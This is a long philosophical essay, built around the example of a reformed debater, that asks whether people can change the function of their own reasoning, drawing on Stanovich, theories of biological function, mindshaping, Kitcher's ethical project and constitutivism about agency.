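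She also has to want to do it. In *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive*, Stanovich separates the ability to form higher-order preferences from the motive to criticise one's desires. He identifies this motive as a desire to act in accordance with reasons, an idea he takes from the philosopher David Velleman, and suggests that people have it to different degrees. A very clever debater with little of this motive could examine her goals but would seldom do so.

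### Who rebels, and why side with her?

Blackmore admires the book but doubts that there is anyone to carry out the rebellion. She ended her own book on memes with the words "there is no one to rebel." Stanovich himself denies that the brain contains an "I" that knows and controls everything in it. Without such a self, Blackmore argues, Stanovich's account contains only replicators and vehicles.

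Stanovich can reply that the rebel is the whole person. When the debater stops herself from making an unfair reply, no separate ruler inside her has to give the order. Some processes in her brain represent a goal, others compare it with what she is about to do, and she keeps quiet as a result. Genes and upbringing explain how she came to have those processes, just as they explain how she came to have hands, but she is still the one who writes with her hands and who stops herself from replying.

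This reply does not answer Blackmore's second question, which is why rational reform should side with the vehicle. Someone might decide that humans are a scourge and put the ecosystem first. Others might care most about the long-term survival of the human species, or think that great science and literature matter more than any individual. The theory of replicators and vehicles does not rule out any of these goals.

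She is right about this. The theory shows that what benefits people can differ from what spreads their genes, but not that they should prefer their own benefit. Stanovich's case is stronger if it concerns the goals people hold after reflection, whether or not those goals are about themselves. A woman who gives up her comfort to protect a forest is pursuing an aim she has examined and kept, rather than serving her own interests as a vehicle or simply serving her genes. On this reading, the rebellion gives people control over their goals without requiring them to be selfish.

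It also leaves open whether those goals are any good. Walter asks whether a drug addict who wants to keep taking drugs would benefit from getting what she wants. Stanovich answers that she should ask whether she wants to want the drug. This helps an addict who hates her addiction, but not one who has thought about her life and is content with it. Stanovich's method does not settle which theory of reasons is right in the second case. On a desire-based theory, there may be nothing more to criticise. On a value-based theory, she could still be making a terrible mistake, which agreement among her preferences would not correct.

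Times Higher Education objects that Stanovich's arguments against religion would work as well against enjoying music or mathematics. A catchy tune does spread whether or not it benefits anyone, but the way an idea spreads is only a reason to examine it. Most people's enjoyment of music does them no harm and does not stop them from asking whether they spend too long on it. The objection is stronger against anyone who demands that every pleasure be useful.

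The debater also inherited the standards she uses for this examination, and if they were all corrupt in the same way, she would not find out. But she can use an inherited standard to criticize its source. The debating society taught her to look for the weak point in any argument, and she can look for the weak point in the society's argument for never conceding. Whether a standard can also give her reason to replace that same standard is a separate problem.

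### A new use and a new function

So far the debater has gained control over her goals, but not over what her reasoning is for. Stanovich has sometimes claimed more. *Rational distinctions and adaptations* (Over and Evans 2001) reports that Stanovich and his collaborator Richard West tie the main function of slow, deliberate thinking to normative rationality rather than evolutionary rationality. This is hard to defend if "function" means selected-effect function, because selection could favour deliberate thinking only for effects that helped to spread genes. Stanovich's argument about goals does not need the claim, because people can pursue their own goals without changing what a trait evolved to do. A couple using contraception, for example, does not change what sexual desire evolved to do.

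In 1982 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for a feature that is useful in a way it was not originally selected for. One of their examples is the black heron, which spreads its wings over shallow water to make shade while it fishes. Wings did not evolve to provide shade, so Gould and Vrba called the shading an effect of the wings and kept "function" for what selection had shaped them to do.

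The debater's search for her own mistakes looks like the heron's use of its wings for shade, a good use of something that evolved for other reasons. But such a use can become a function over time. If herons with broader wings caught more fish and left more young, selection would begin to preserve broad wings partly because of the shade. How soon the shade would then count as a function of the wings depends on the theory of functions, and so does whether finding her own mistakes counts as a function of the debater's reasoning.

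### Four theories applied to the debater

On the original-selection theory, a trait's function is the effect for which it first spread. If human reasoning spread because it helped people to persuade and to judge one another's arguments, then that is what the debater's reasoning is for, and her new habit is an exaptation however long she keeps it up. The theory has trouble with traits that have lost their old functions. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, gives the example of ostrich wings. They exist partly because the wings of distant ancestors enabled flight, yet hardly anyone would say that they are failing to do their job.

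**Recent selection.** In 1994 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's function is whatever explains why selection has maintained it in the recent past. Ostrich wings have long been useless for flying, so on this view flight is no longer their function. Capraru thinks that theories based on a trait's history have still not explained how a trait can lose its function in this way. If people in recent generations have had more surviving children because they reasoned well about their own mistakes, finding mistakes may already be one of the functions of human reasoning. But the debater would have had no part in giving reasoning that function, because even recent selection takes generations and one woman's habits make almost no difference to it.

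Customs can change faster than bodies. On an account that bases function on recent copying, a debating drill could get a new function within a few years, so the debater who started the change might live to see it. But the capacity that people use in the drill would keep its old function.

**Individual learning.** Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) argues that signals in an animal's brain can acquire functions through what the animal learns during its life. Dretske compares learning to wiring a thermostat. A metal strip bends as a room cools, and an electrician connects it to the furnace. Tonight's cold explains why the furnace comes on now. But the bending turns on the furnace rather than the lights because the electrician wired it that way, using the strip because its bending indicates the temperature. Learning can make similar connections in the brain. A jay that gets sick after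 eating a monarch butterfly later turns away at the sight of a monarch's wings. Learning has connected an inner signal to this movement because of what the signal indicates. On Dretske's account, the signal thereby acquires the function of indicating it.

Suppose the debater feels slightly uneasy whenever someone makes a good point against her. When she competed, the unease prompted a rebuttal, because rebuttals won marks. She decides to pause and check her view whenever she feels it. Over several months the checks keep turning up mistakes, finding them saves her from worse ones, and checking becomes automatic. The unease now causes her to check because it indicates that something may be wrong with her view. If Dretske is right, events in her own life have given the unease the function of indicating this.

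Her intention is not enough to produce this result, because the habit must persist because it finds mistakes. If her friends praise her whenever she admits a mistake, and the praise keeps the habit going, she has learned a new way to win approval. She can make the right outcome more likely by practising on questions whose answers she can look up, or by writing down predictions and checking them later. She would learn much less from arguing about abortion, because nothing that happens afterwards is likely to show her that she was wrong.

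Dong and Piccinini's *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes organisational accounts, on which a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part. For example, the heart pumps blood that nourishes the body, and the body keeps the heart alive. These accounts base a part's function on how the organism works now, so a trait can have a function without generations of selection.

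The implication for the debater depends on which system she belongs to or makes up. Her reasoning helps keep her body alive, and her body keeps her reasoning going. Finding an error about a dangerous medicine would contribute to that system, but finding one about a tax probably would not. Perhaps a person's way of life can also maintain itself. If admitting mistakes brought her honest friends, and their company kept her looking for mistakes, the search and the friendships would help sustain each other. It is uncertain whether friendships and habits form the right kind of system. The theory comes from biology, and nobody has shown that it can be extended this far without giving functions to almost any self-reinforcing habit.

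Organisational accounts may also be too narrow. Capraru mentions the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which changes the behaviour of infected mice in a way that helps the parasite spread. The change does not help maintain the mouse, or the mouse and parasite together, but spreading the parasite certainly looks like its function. Dong and Piccinini favour a related theory on which functions are regular contributions to survival, development, reproduction or helping others. On their theory, a new mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar can have a function before selection has had time to act on it. The debater's new habit could likewise have a function once it regularly helped her or other people, but she would not have chosen the goals that gave it one.

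| Theory | What gives reasoning its function | Can the debater change it in her lifetime? |
|---|---|---|
| Original selection | The effect for which reasoning first spread | No. She gives it a new use. |
| Recent selection | The effect that explains why selection has lately maintained it | Not for the capacity, though she may help to change a custom. |
| Individual learning | What her own learning has put it in charge of doing | Yes, for particular signals and habits, if they persist because they find mistakes. |
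| Self-maintaining system | What it contributes to a system that also maintains it | Perhaps, if her way of life counts as such a system. |

Dretske's account therefore gives her the clearest opportunity to change what her reasoning is for, but only in part. She can give a new function to her unease and to her habit of checking. Her general capacity to recognise and weigh reasons did not come from learning, because she had it before she learned anything. She could change what that capacity is for only if the organisational account were correct and "self-maintaining system" were understood broadly.

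Millikan would agree that the learned habit is for finding mistakes, but would trace this function back to an evolved learning mechanism. Dretske puts more weight on the individual's history, because he wants to explain why a particular animal behaves as it does. Evolution explains why the debater can learn from her mistakes at all, but not why she now checks her view when other debaters with much the same brain look for a rebuttal. Her decision to practise and the mistakes she found by practising explain that. If this is what we want to know when we ask what her habit is for, she has changed its function herself.

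## The view that people reshape reasoning through social practices

The debater had help building her new habit of checking her views. Other people taught her what bias is, and that people should be able to say what would change their minds. Her friend pointed out when she was dodging a question. Some philosophers think people usually change themselves in this way. They agree that a person can reshape her own thinking, but think she does it with words, rules and relationships she gets from her society.

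### Shaping minds and reading them

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe, want and intend. Most philosophers have treated it as mindreading, which means working out someone's mental states in order to explain or predict what she does. In *Mindshaping* (2013), Tadeusz Zawidzki puts more weight on the social practices that make minds fit shared norms, such as teaching, imitation and holding people to account. He calls these practices mindshaping. As de Bruin (2016) explains in *First-person Folk Psychology*, people who have learned the same norms present themselves in ways that others already know how to interpret, so they have less guessing to do about each other's thoughts.

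In *Mind-making practices* (2015), the philosopher Victoria McGeer compares this to chess. A beginner can memorise the rules quickly, but she needs practice and correction to play well. As she improves, she begins to understand what other players are trying to do, because they choose their moves by the same rules and strategies. If her opponent moves a rook diagonally, she assumes that one of them is mistaken, rather than trying to work out what unusual rule he is following. They then settle who was mistaken.

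McGeer thinks people treat beliefs and desires in much the same way. They share norms about what to believe given the evidence, what to want given their needs, and what to do given both. A squirrel that runs up a tree to escape a dog roughly but blindly conforms to such norms. People can also put the norms into words, argue about what they require, and adjust their own thinking to fit.

### From a statement to a commitment

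Suppose the debater tells her friend that she believes a new tax is working. On the mindreading view, she has looked inward, found a belief and reported it. McGeer thinks she more likely considered the tax and made up her mind about it. This also explains why other people usually take her word for what she believes. She has authority because the belief is hers to form, so she does not need a better view of her own mind than they have.

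Her statement gives her friend grounds to expect her to have some evidence, not to tell a colleague the opposite tomorrow, and to reconsider if the evidence changes. When the next figures are bad and she carries on as before, her friend asks how she can still believe that the tax is working. She has to explain herself, offer an excuse or change her mind. After enough conversations like this, she starts to ask herself the question before her friend does. What she says about her beliefs becomes more reliable, partly because she has made herself live up to it.

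Sincerely saying that you will do something may not be enough to make you do it. De Bruin describes someone who has decided to stop smoking but keeps lighting cigarettes. Each time she reconsiders, she concludes again that she should stop. Her partner suggests that she look at what sets off the habit, such as stress or the company of smokers, and ask her friends not to give her cigarettes. The philosopher Richard Moran would think this bad advice, because she would be managing herself as if she were somebody else instead of deciding what to do. McGeer disagrees, holding that when the smoker says she will stop, she commits herself to doing what it takes, including getting help from others and changing her surroundings.

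McGeer explains values in a similar way. On her account, a value is a desire that a person thinks she ought to have and tries to regulate herself by, even if it is weaker than her other desires. The debater's concern for truth might begin as such a desire, much weaker than her enjoyment of a crushing reply. She tells her friends about it, and they remind her of it when she forgets. In time it may become a final value, unless she comes to want only their approval.

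Some of McGeer's evidence concerns autism. Psychologists have often studied autistic people's difficulty in understanding others, but other people have just as much trouble understanding them. McGeer thinks we should expect this if understanding depends on shared norms. However, a mindreading theory could explain it too. If people understand others by imagining themselves in their place, they will do badly with anyone whose mind works very differently from theirs.

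Peters, in *The Complementarity of Mindshaping and Mindreading*, treats the two activities as complementary. This seems right, since the debater's friend has to notice what she believes before criticising her for it. But McGeer's account of commitment requires only that people hold one another to what they say and change as a result, whichever activity matters more.

These changes are not always for the better. McGeer notes that people can enforce norms that support unjust relations between races or sexes. The debating society also held its members to account, but for whether they won.

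### Learning to notice one's own thinking

To live up to what she has said, the debater has to notice when she is unsure or has stopped listening. Psychologists call the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking metacognition. In *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and colleagues propose that people learn important parts of it from one another. They accept that some monitoring needs no teaching, because other animals do it. Monkeys, for example, more often decline a memory test when they are likely to fail it. But they think culture helps people distinguish, interpret and communicate their inner signals. A child who hesitates over a puzzle might learn from her father's remarks that her hesitation means she isn't sure.

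Zawidzki (2021) similarly treats the concepts people use to think about their own thinking as tools for social life, although he thinks mastering them depends on a simpler kind of monitoring that requires no concepts.

Some of the evidence comes from people working in pairs. Bahrami and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays and asked which contained a faint target. When partners saw about equally well and could discuss their disagreements, they did better together than the better of the two did alone. Fusaroli and colleagues later found that pairs gained more if they settled on the same words for how confident they were. People can evidently develop a shared and useful way to talk about confidence, but these studies do not show that they learned to feel more or less confident.

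Training experiments test that more directly, but their results conflict. Carpenter and colleagues (2019) had 61 people practise a visual task over eight sessions. They gave 29 of them feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and the rest feedback only on their answers. The first group's confidence became better calibrated, even on a memory task they had not practised. Rouy and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with rewards in every session and more consistent instructions, and found moderate evidence that the training had no effect.

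Comparisons between cultures offer some support. Van der Plas and colleagues (2022) found that Chinese students were better at recognising their own errors than British students who did equally well on the task. Upbringing could explain the difference, but the study does not identify which practices were responsible. The hypothesis is therefore more convincing about how people interpret and describe their doubts than about how well they detect them. If it is right only about interpretation and description, the debater still uses skills she learned from other people whenever she examines herself.

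### Ethics as a technology

The norms that people hold each other to have changed a great deal over time. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher explained how ethical norms might have changed. His *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012) describes ethics as a social technology that people have been working out together for tens of thousands of years.

Kitcher's history begins with ancestors who lived much as chimpanzees and bonobos do now. These animals have some capacity for what he calls psychological altruism. An altruist in this sense brings her wishes closer to another's because she sees what the other wants, not because she expects a reward. This capacity lets the animals live in groups, but it often fails, for instance when one of them sees a tempting piece of food. They then spend a lot of time making peace. At the tensest times, chimpanzees may huddle together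 for up to six hours a day.

According to Kitcher, humans began to prevent some of these conflicts by giving themselves commands, such as "Don't do that!", when they could see that an action would cause trouble. At first they obeyed out of fear, but successful groups also learned to use pride, awe and solidarity to motivate obedience. The first rules probably required sharing and forbade starting fights. Kitcher concludes that the original function of ethics was to remedy altruism failures, in which someone does not respond to wishes she could easily perceive.

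He uses "function" a little differently from Millikan. For him, a thing's function comes from a problem it helps to solve, whether or not anyone understands the problem. The people who made the first rules would have noticed the quarrels without knowing that limited altruism caused them.

A technology can get better at its old function or acquire a new one. Kitcher's example is transport, which originally served to get people to more places, faster and with less effort. A quicker boat serves that function better. But motor vehicles created new problems, such as how to keep drivers from colliding at junctions. Traffic signals, driving lessons and insurance exist to solve those problems, so transport technology now has functions it did not have at first.

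Kitcher thinks something similar happened in ethics. Rules about sharing made it important to have enough to share, so people divided up the work and stored food for hard times. Different kinds of work required different talents, and people eventually came to want lives in which they could develop their own. Ethics therefore gained a new function, which was to expand what people could do with their lives. The new function can conflict with the original one, because a society that helps its most talented members flourish may neglect the others, just as faster travel may be less safe.

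Practices of argument could change in the same two ways. If the debating society first taught cross-examination to help members persuade, a sharper style of questioning would refine that function. If members then began to invent statistics, the society might appoint someone to check them. The checking would have a different function, catching false claims, and would be needed because of a problem the contest had created. The debater could propose this check, but it would last only if others kept it up.

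### Does the old function still hold?

Kitcher says that the original function of ethics "remains primary". In *The function of morality*, Smyth (2016) questions whether ancient history can support a claim like this. White fur spread among polar bears because it hid them in the white Arctic. We can infer the fur's present function from its past because the Arctic is still white. If people moved some polar bears to the Amazon, and their descendants were still white a thousand generations later, something other than camouflage would have to explain why.

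Smyth turns this into a condition he calls Continuity. When we infer a practice's present function from its origin, the inference is strong only if the circumstances that once let the practice serve its function still hold and have held in the recent past. The circumstances need not be physically the same, since white paint would hide a polar bear as well as snow does.

He argues that morality fails this condition. Most evolutionary accounts assume groups of about 50 to 150 people who met face to face and could tolerate few cheats. In an earlier model of Kitcher's, some individuals cooperate with anyone who has never cheated them, while others cheat any partner who will still deal with them. The cooperators hold out only if the group is small and people seldom leave, because cheats then soon run out of partners, whereas in a modern city they can always find strangers to cheat.

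Courts, police forces and markets may also now serve many of the purposes morality once served. Morality might persist for different reasons. Smyth cites research suggesting that American politicians who reject compromise on moral grounds are more likely to win elections. If so, moral language might survive in politics partly because it divides people.

Smyth's point is about evidence, and he recommends looking at recent history instead, much as Godfrey-Smith does for biological traits. His argument does not show that ethics has lost its original function, and he does not claim that it does. He also objects that Kitcher allows ethics to acquire new functions but assumes without argument that they must be connected to the original one.

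*Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* (2012) contains Kitcher's best answer to this objection, although he had not seen the objection when he wrote the paper. People still depend on one another and still often ignore one another's wishes, so the problem that gave ethics its function remains. This reply works better for Kitcher than it would for Millikan, because he ties functions to problems rather than to the selection of traits. But it does not fully answer Smyth, because a problem can persist while courts take over the job of solving it. Kitcher would still need to show that ethics is helping to solve it.

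Kitcher also argues that anyone who now wants to abandon the original function, perhaps to promote the achievements of a gifted few, has to say whose wishes no longer count and how everyone could go on working out rules together. He doubts that anyone can do this coherently. He offers his own preference for the original function as a proposal for others to discuss, since he thinks no expert can settle how much weight each function should get. If he is right, what ethics is for is partly up to the people who practise it, and they have to decide it together.

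### A darker history

The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks Kitcher has the history wrong. In *Morality's Dark Past* (Sterelny 2012), he argues that people learned to cooperate mainly through sympathy, self-control and enjoyment of doing things together. They came to trust one another by facing danger side by side, for example when they drove predators away from a carcass. Explicit rules could not have started this process, because stating rules takes language, and language already requires a good deal of cooperation. The kind of punishment chimpanzees use would not have helped either, since it mostly protects the strongest males' position.

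Sterelny suggests that explicit norms came later, as a way to divide goods. When everyone helped to chase hyenas from a kill, equal shares were an obvious solution. Once some people fished, others made tools and others hunted in small parties with bows, a fair share was harder to determine. A customary rule saved them from arguing about it every time.

After people took up farming, elites found another use for norms. Early states spent heavily on religions that taught ordinary people that their rulers had special links to the gods. Sterelny doubts that so many rulers would have wasted their money, so he infers that the teaching helped keep them in power. He admits that his history is oversimplified and partly speculative, but the spending is good evidence that rulers expected norms to serve them.

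Kitcher replies that emotions and rules strengthened each other. In his account, a little cooperation made people more sympathetic, and thinking about what had gone well led them to better rules. He agrees that rules have also created divisions and distorted people's sympathies, and he thinks that he and Sterelny disagree mainly about how much each cause mattered. He may be right about the early history, for which neither has much direct evidence. But Sterelny's account of the last ten thousand years raises a problem for anyone who relies on social tools to change herself. The people who hold her to a norm may be helping someone else exploit her, perhaps without knowing it.

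### John Woolman and slavery

If the debater's words, standards and ways of noticing her doubts all came from other people, perhaps her efforts only pass on those people's influence and she is not reshaping herself. The life of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker whom Kitcher discusses at length, is a good test of this.

When Woolman was a young man, his employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. He did so, but it troubled him. Over the following months he thought about it, talked to other Quakers and argued with people who defended slavery. He then spent years travelling, preaching and writing against slavery. In 1758 the main Quaker body in the Philadelphia region barred from its business meetings any members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 it forbade its members to own them.

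Woolman reasoned with the ideas his society had given him. His journal is full of reflection on a Christian's duty and replies to people who understood that duty differently. Kitcher notes that it contains no vivid descriptions of the suffering of slaves and no sudden moment of discovery. Woolman could not simply trust his unease about slavery, because he knew that devout people around him did not share it. He became confident that slavery was wrong only after long discussion.

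But Woolman's neighbours had the same Bible and went to the same meetings, and most of them accepted slavery, so what they all shared cannot explain why he came to oppose it. Something in his temperament or upbringing may have made him more easily troubled, but that would not make his opposition somebody else's work. A girl who learns arithmetic from her teacher may later find a mistake in the teacher's accounts. The lessons explain how she was able to find it, but she found it herself. Woolman likewise used what his elders had taught him to reach a conclusion that many of them rejected.

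It is less certain how much Woolman's reasons changed the shared standard. Sterelny points out that moral reforms often coincide with economic and political upheaval, so the arguments for a reform may not have caused it. The Quakers made their 1758 decision during a war that had led many of them to leave Pennsylvania's government and become stricter about their members' conduct. Other Quakers had attacked slavery before Woolman. Kitcher himself accepts that moral progress has owed a lot to fortunate shifts in power. Woolman's criticism most likely helped change the rule because other people took it up when they were ready to. He needed their support to change the rule, although he could change his own mind largely through reflection and conversation.

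In Kitcher's terms, Woolman refined the original function of ethics, because he got people to recognise the neglect of slaves' wishes as an altruism failure. Michael Smith, in *Function and Truth in Ethics*, gives a reason to doubt that the function extends this far. If ethics exists to keep people cooperating, it requires them to respond to others only as much as cooperation needs, and members of a society can ignore a great deal of suffering and still cooperate. In reply to a related objection, Kitcher argues that social tension is only a symptom, like pain from a disease, and that ethics treats the underlying failure to respond to others. This lets him count Woolman's work as progress even where slavery had not caused social tension. It also makes the function harder to establish from history, since early people would have noticed the tension but not its cause.

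Buchanan (2012) argues in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* that Kitcher needs a fuller account of how people came to reflect on their norms and revise them. Kitcher concedes that he said too little about people reasoning with one another. McGeer's account can supply part of what is missing, because people who can hold each other to a norm already have an occasion to question it. When someone challenges a friend for breaking a norm, the two may end up arguing about what the norm is or should be.

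The debater could use such an occasion at her old society. When a judge marks her down for conceding a point, she can ask whether a good debater should have to defend a claim she knows to be false. If the members agree that she shouldn't, the new rule will shape people who have never met her, and her too if she goes back to compete.

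## The view that some standards cannot be changed because agency depends on them

Constitutivists think there is a limit to how far people can change what counts as good reasoning. On their view, some standards bind every agent because nothing counts as an agent unless it is subject to them. A debater can give up her love of winning and, with enough help, change what her society counts as good debating, but constitutivists think she cannot escape these standards and still be someone who acts.

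*Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* (Katsafanas 2018) explains the view that a single feature both makes an event an action and provides a standard for judging actions. The usual comparison is with chess. A player who slides her bishop along a row has not made a chess move, not even a bad one. A legal move can still be bad if it takes her further from checkmate. People could invent a game in which bishops move along rows, but it would be a different game.

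Constitutivists also have to allow for bad actions. People often intend an end without intending the necessary means, and they are still agents when they do. Many constitutivists therefore appeal to aims or dispositions. For example, *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* describes James Dreier's view that agents are disposed to reason by a rule requiring them to take the means to their ends. The debater may sometimes break this rule, but if Dreier is right, she cannot lose the disposition altogether and go on acting.

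### The general argument

Constitutivists disagree about which standards agency depends on, but their case for a limit on self-modification can take this form:

1. Nothing is an agent unless it has a certain aim, or a disposition to follow a certain principle.
2. That aim or principle sets a standard by which an agent's choices are good or bad as choices.
3. So every agent is subject to the standard, whatever else she values.
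4. When an agent deliberately changes herself, she makes a choice.
5. So the standard applies to every change she chooses to make to herself, including an attempt to get rid of the standard.
6. If she lost the aim or disposition, she would no longer be an agent.
7. Therefore no agent can free herself from the standard and remain an agent.

The conclusion follows easily if the first two premises are true, so much of the dispute is about whether any interesting aim or principle satisfies them. Philosophers also disagree about how much it matters that a standard applies to someone. In the argument, a standard's applying to her means only that her choices can be better or worse as choices, just as a move can be better or worse as a chess move. Most constitutivists also want to show that she has a real reason to meet the standard. The argument does not need this, but its conclusion would matter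 much less if she had no reason to obey the standard she could not escape.

### Korsgaard on acting as a whole person

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard starts by asking what makes an action a person's own. Suppose the debater hears a weak argument at dinner and makes a cruel reply without thinking. The next day she says it just slipped out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* explains that Korsgaard distinguishes events like this, which come from part of a person, from actions, which come from the person as a whole. She compares a person to a state. If a few citizens attack a neighbouring country, their state has not gone to war, because its government has not decided to by the procedures in its constitution. A person also needs a constitution, meaning a settled way of deciding what to do.

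Korsgaard argues that this requires the person to identify with a principle of choice. The principle joins an act to an end, such as setting the table in order to be ready before the guests arrive. It also has to be general, because if the debater would drop her principle as soon as another impulse came along, making a decision would be no different from acting on her strongest impulse.

Korsgaard derives two standards from this, both taken from Immanuel Kant. The hypothetical imperative is roughly the rule of means-end coherence. The categorical imperative requires people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Roughly, everyone must be able to act on the principle at once without defeating its purpose. Suppose the debater's principle was to invent statistics to persuade the judges. If every debater did this, judges would stop believing statistics. Inventing them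 would then persuade no one, so her principle fails the test.

If Korsgaard is right, the debater can change nearly all of her ends, but she cannot exempt herself from these two imperatives. Refusing to choose will not exempt her either, because refusing is also an action.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Korsgaard's own comparison of a person to a state to raise a doubt. A state that tried to make everything within its borders its own action would be totalitarian. Liberal states come close to this only in emergencies, as when the American government took over much of industry in the Second World War. Otherwise they let people compete in markets under shared rules. Perhaps a person could work this way too. The debater could let her love of winning compete with her curiosity, under a few rules that stop either from ruining her friendships. Much of what she did would then come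 from one motive or the other rather than from her as a whole, and this would not obviously be a worse way to live.

Korsgaard replies that nobody can choose a character that would stop being unified in some circumstances, because moral principles are supposed to keep a person unified whatever happens. According to the encyclopedia, her argument for this is too opaque to reconstruct without controversy. And even if the debater wants to stay unified whatever happens, she may not need Kant's principles to do it, since fanatics can be remarkably unified too.

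### Velleman on making sense to oneself

David Velleman thinks far less is beyond revision. He also starts by asking what makes a motive the agent's own. The debater might disown her cruel reply by blaming the wine. Her higher-order preferences cannot settle what is really hers, because she could disown those too, perhaps by blaming her old coach. Velleman therefore looks for a motive that no agent can disown. He proposes the desire to act for reasons, an idea that Stanovich borrowed from him. On his view, someone who gave up this desire would no longer be an agent.

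He also wants to use this desire to explain what reasons are, and it would be circular to say that reasons are whatever satisfies a desire to act for reasons. He therefore describes the desire as one to make sense to oneself, or to know what one is doing. A good reason for an action is then something that makes the action intelligible to the person who does it.

Suppose a friend makes a good point against the debater, who wants both to win and to learn. The debater thinks of herself as someone who is trying to find her mistakes, so she could easily explain why she conceded, but would be puzzled if she cleverly evaded the point. Her wish to learn and her drive to understand herself together lead her to concede. Velleman treats her decision to concede as a prediction that she will, which comes true partly because she wants to understand what she is doing.

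Velleman first thought that an action made sense mainly because of the desires behind it. He later added that an action can make sense as part of a story, as when anger follows the denial of a loss, or because it is in character. On any of these versions, the debater could change all her other values as long as she could make sense of herself afterwards. The drive to make sense of herself would still affect how she changed. Crushing an opponent makes excellent sense given her past, so the drive would favour that old habit until she had a different story to tell about herself. Velleman also expects the drive to move people towards something like Kantian morality, because this would make them easier to understand. But he considers morality a likely result of agency over time, whereas Korsgaard considers it a condition of agency.

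Many readers doubt that everyone has this drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions lecturers who face students with no apparent wish to understand anything. Velleman cites research on cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. But they do this without noticing, and it disturbs them when someone points it out. This suggests that people want a story that makes sense, whether or not it is true, which is a less admirable standard than self-knowledge.

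The encyclopedia also reports Katsafanas's objection to both theories. Unity and self-knowledge come in degrees, and he thinks neither theory can explain what it is to have more or less of them. If he is right, neither theory can identify the point at which a person changing herself would stop being an agent.

### The shmagent

In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch introduced the "shmagent", a being as similar to an agent as possible without the feature that supposedly makes something an agent. If Velleman tells a shmagent that she is not an agent because she does not aim to understand herself, she can ask why she should want to be an agent.

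Enoch allows that agency may have constitutive standards, but he doubts that this gives anyone a reason to obey them. Suppose someone makes up a game of stealing food from children and then finds that he cannot stop playing. A skilful theft is a good move in the game, but neither this nor his inability to stop gives him a reason to steal. He would need some other reason to play well. If agents likewise need some other reason to obey the standards of agency, then reasons do not ultimately come from those standards.

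Silverstein's *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* addresses a different problem, but it suggests one way in which becoming a shmagent might be a loss. He discusses a man who runs out of his burning house and leaves his family inside. We criticise the man for acting for a bad reason, which makes sense only if he is the kind of creature that can respond to good reasons as good reasons. If the debater lost this ability, she would lose the means she was using to improve herself, because her friend's objections could no longer persuade her. They might still change her, but only as a knock on the head might.

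But a shmagent need not lose so much. In *Rationality, Shmationality*, Leffler (2024) imagines Martians who act on ordinary beliefs and desires but have no built-in commitment to the categorical imperative. On Korsgaard's account they are not agents, yet they may be intelligent and think carefully about what to do. Leffler also imagines someone who is committed to the categorical imperative except on Tuesdays. Every Tuesday a murderer knocks and asks whether her friend is inside. If the categorical imperative forbids lying, her exception lets her lie to save her friend, and it is hard to see what she has lost.

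Constitutivists face a trade-off between how much they place beyond revision and how much a person would lose by ceasing to be an agent. If agency requires only the ability to respond to reasons, losing it would be a disaster, but little else is beyond revision. Adding a commitment to Kantian morality puts much more beyond revision, but a person could then stop being an agent in this sense and keep most of what she cares about. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, reports a related charge. Critics accuse constitutivists of using a very general idea of agency to argue that nobody can escape it, then deriving its standards from a special kind of agency that people could do without.

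### Replies to Enoch

The philosopher Luca Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess because nobody can step outside it to ask whether to take part. Anyone who asks for practical reasons and weighs the answers is already exercising agency. Velleman adds that the question "Why be an agent?" needs some standard for a correct answer, just as nobody can answer "How does one win?" without knowing which game it is about. If the question is about what to choose, he thinks we have to answer it by the standards of choice.

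Enoch responds with the example of a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy papers, because writing them corrupts the mind. She is inconsistent, but if her argument is sound, other philosophers should still stop writing papers. Likewise, an objection to the standards of agency could be sound even if only agents could raise it. Ferrero answers that agents may be able to meet such an objection from within agency, and that Enoch has not shown otherwise. This reply is fair, but it does not show that agents can meet the objection.

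Velleman's comparison does not settle the matter either. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* describes a chess player who has made a bet and will probably lose her home unless she loses the game. The rules of chess determine how to win, but not whether she should try. Velleman assumes that standards outside agency cannot bear on a choice in this way, which is what Enoch disputes. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that only agents could ask Enoch's question. A being that could think but never act might follow his argument and wonder whether agents have any reason to be agents.

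Ferrero and Velleman make it plausible that the debater cannot decide whether to remain an agent without exercising her agency. This supports steps 4 and 5 of the general argument, but it does not show that she has a reason to obey the standard that applies to her.

*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* offers a better reply, that constitutivism does not require a reason to be an agent. An apple is red partly because of how its surface reflects light, but those surface properties do not have to be red themselves. Similarly, facts about agency could give people reasons without a prior reason to be an agent. Enoch has in effect conceded that his comparison with games does not prove that agency works like a game.

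This shows that the objection does not refute constitutivism in general. But constitutivists still have to explain why agency gives people reasons when the food-stealing game does not. The paper suggests that reasons are the considerations that good deliberation takes into account, and that deliberating well may simply be deliberating well as an agent. It is not deliberating well as a jewel thief, who ignores many good reasons not to steal. To show that agency is different, constitutivists would have to describe it without building morality into the description, and then show that its standards match our firmest judgments about what people have reason to do. Many philosophers doubt that they can. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, describes something like a consensus that nothing substantive follows from any account of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial.

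### Two senses of "cannot change"

When constitutivists claim that no agent can change a standard, they might mean that an agent who changed it would stop being an agent, or that no agent could have a reason to change it. The general argument supports only the first claim.

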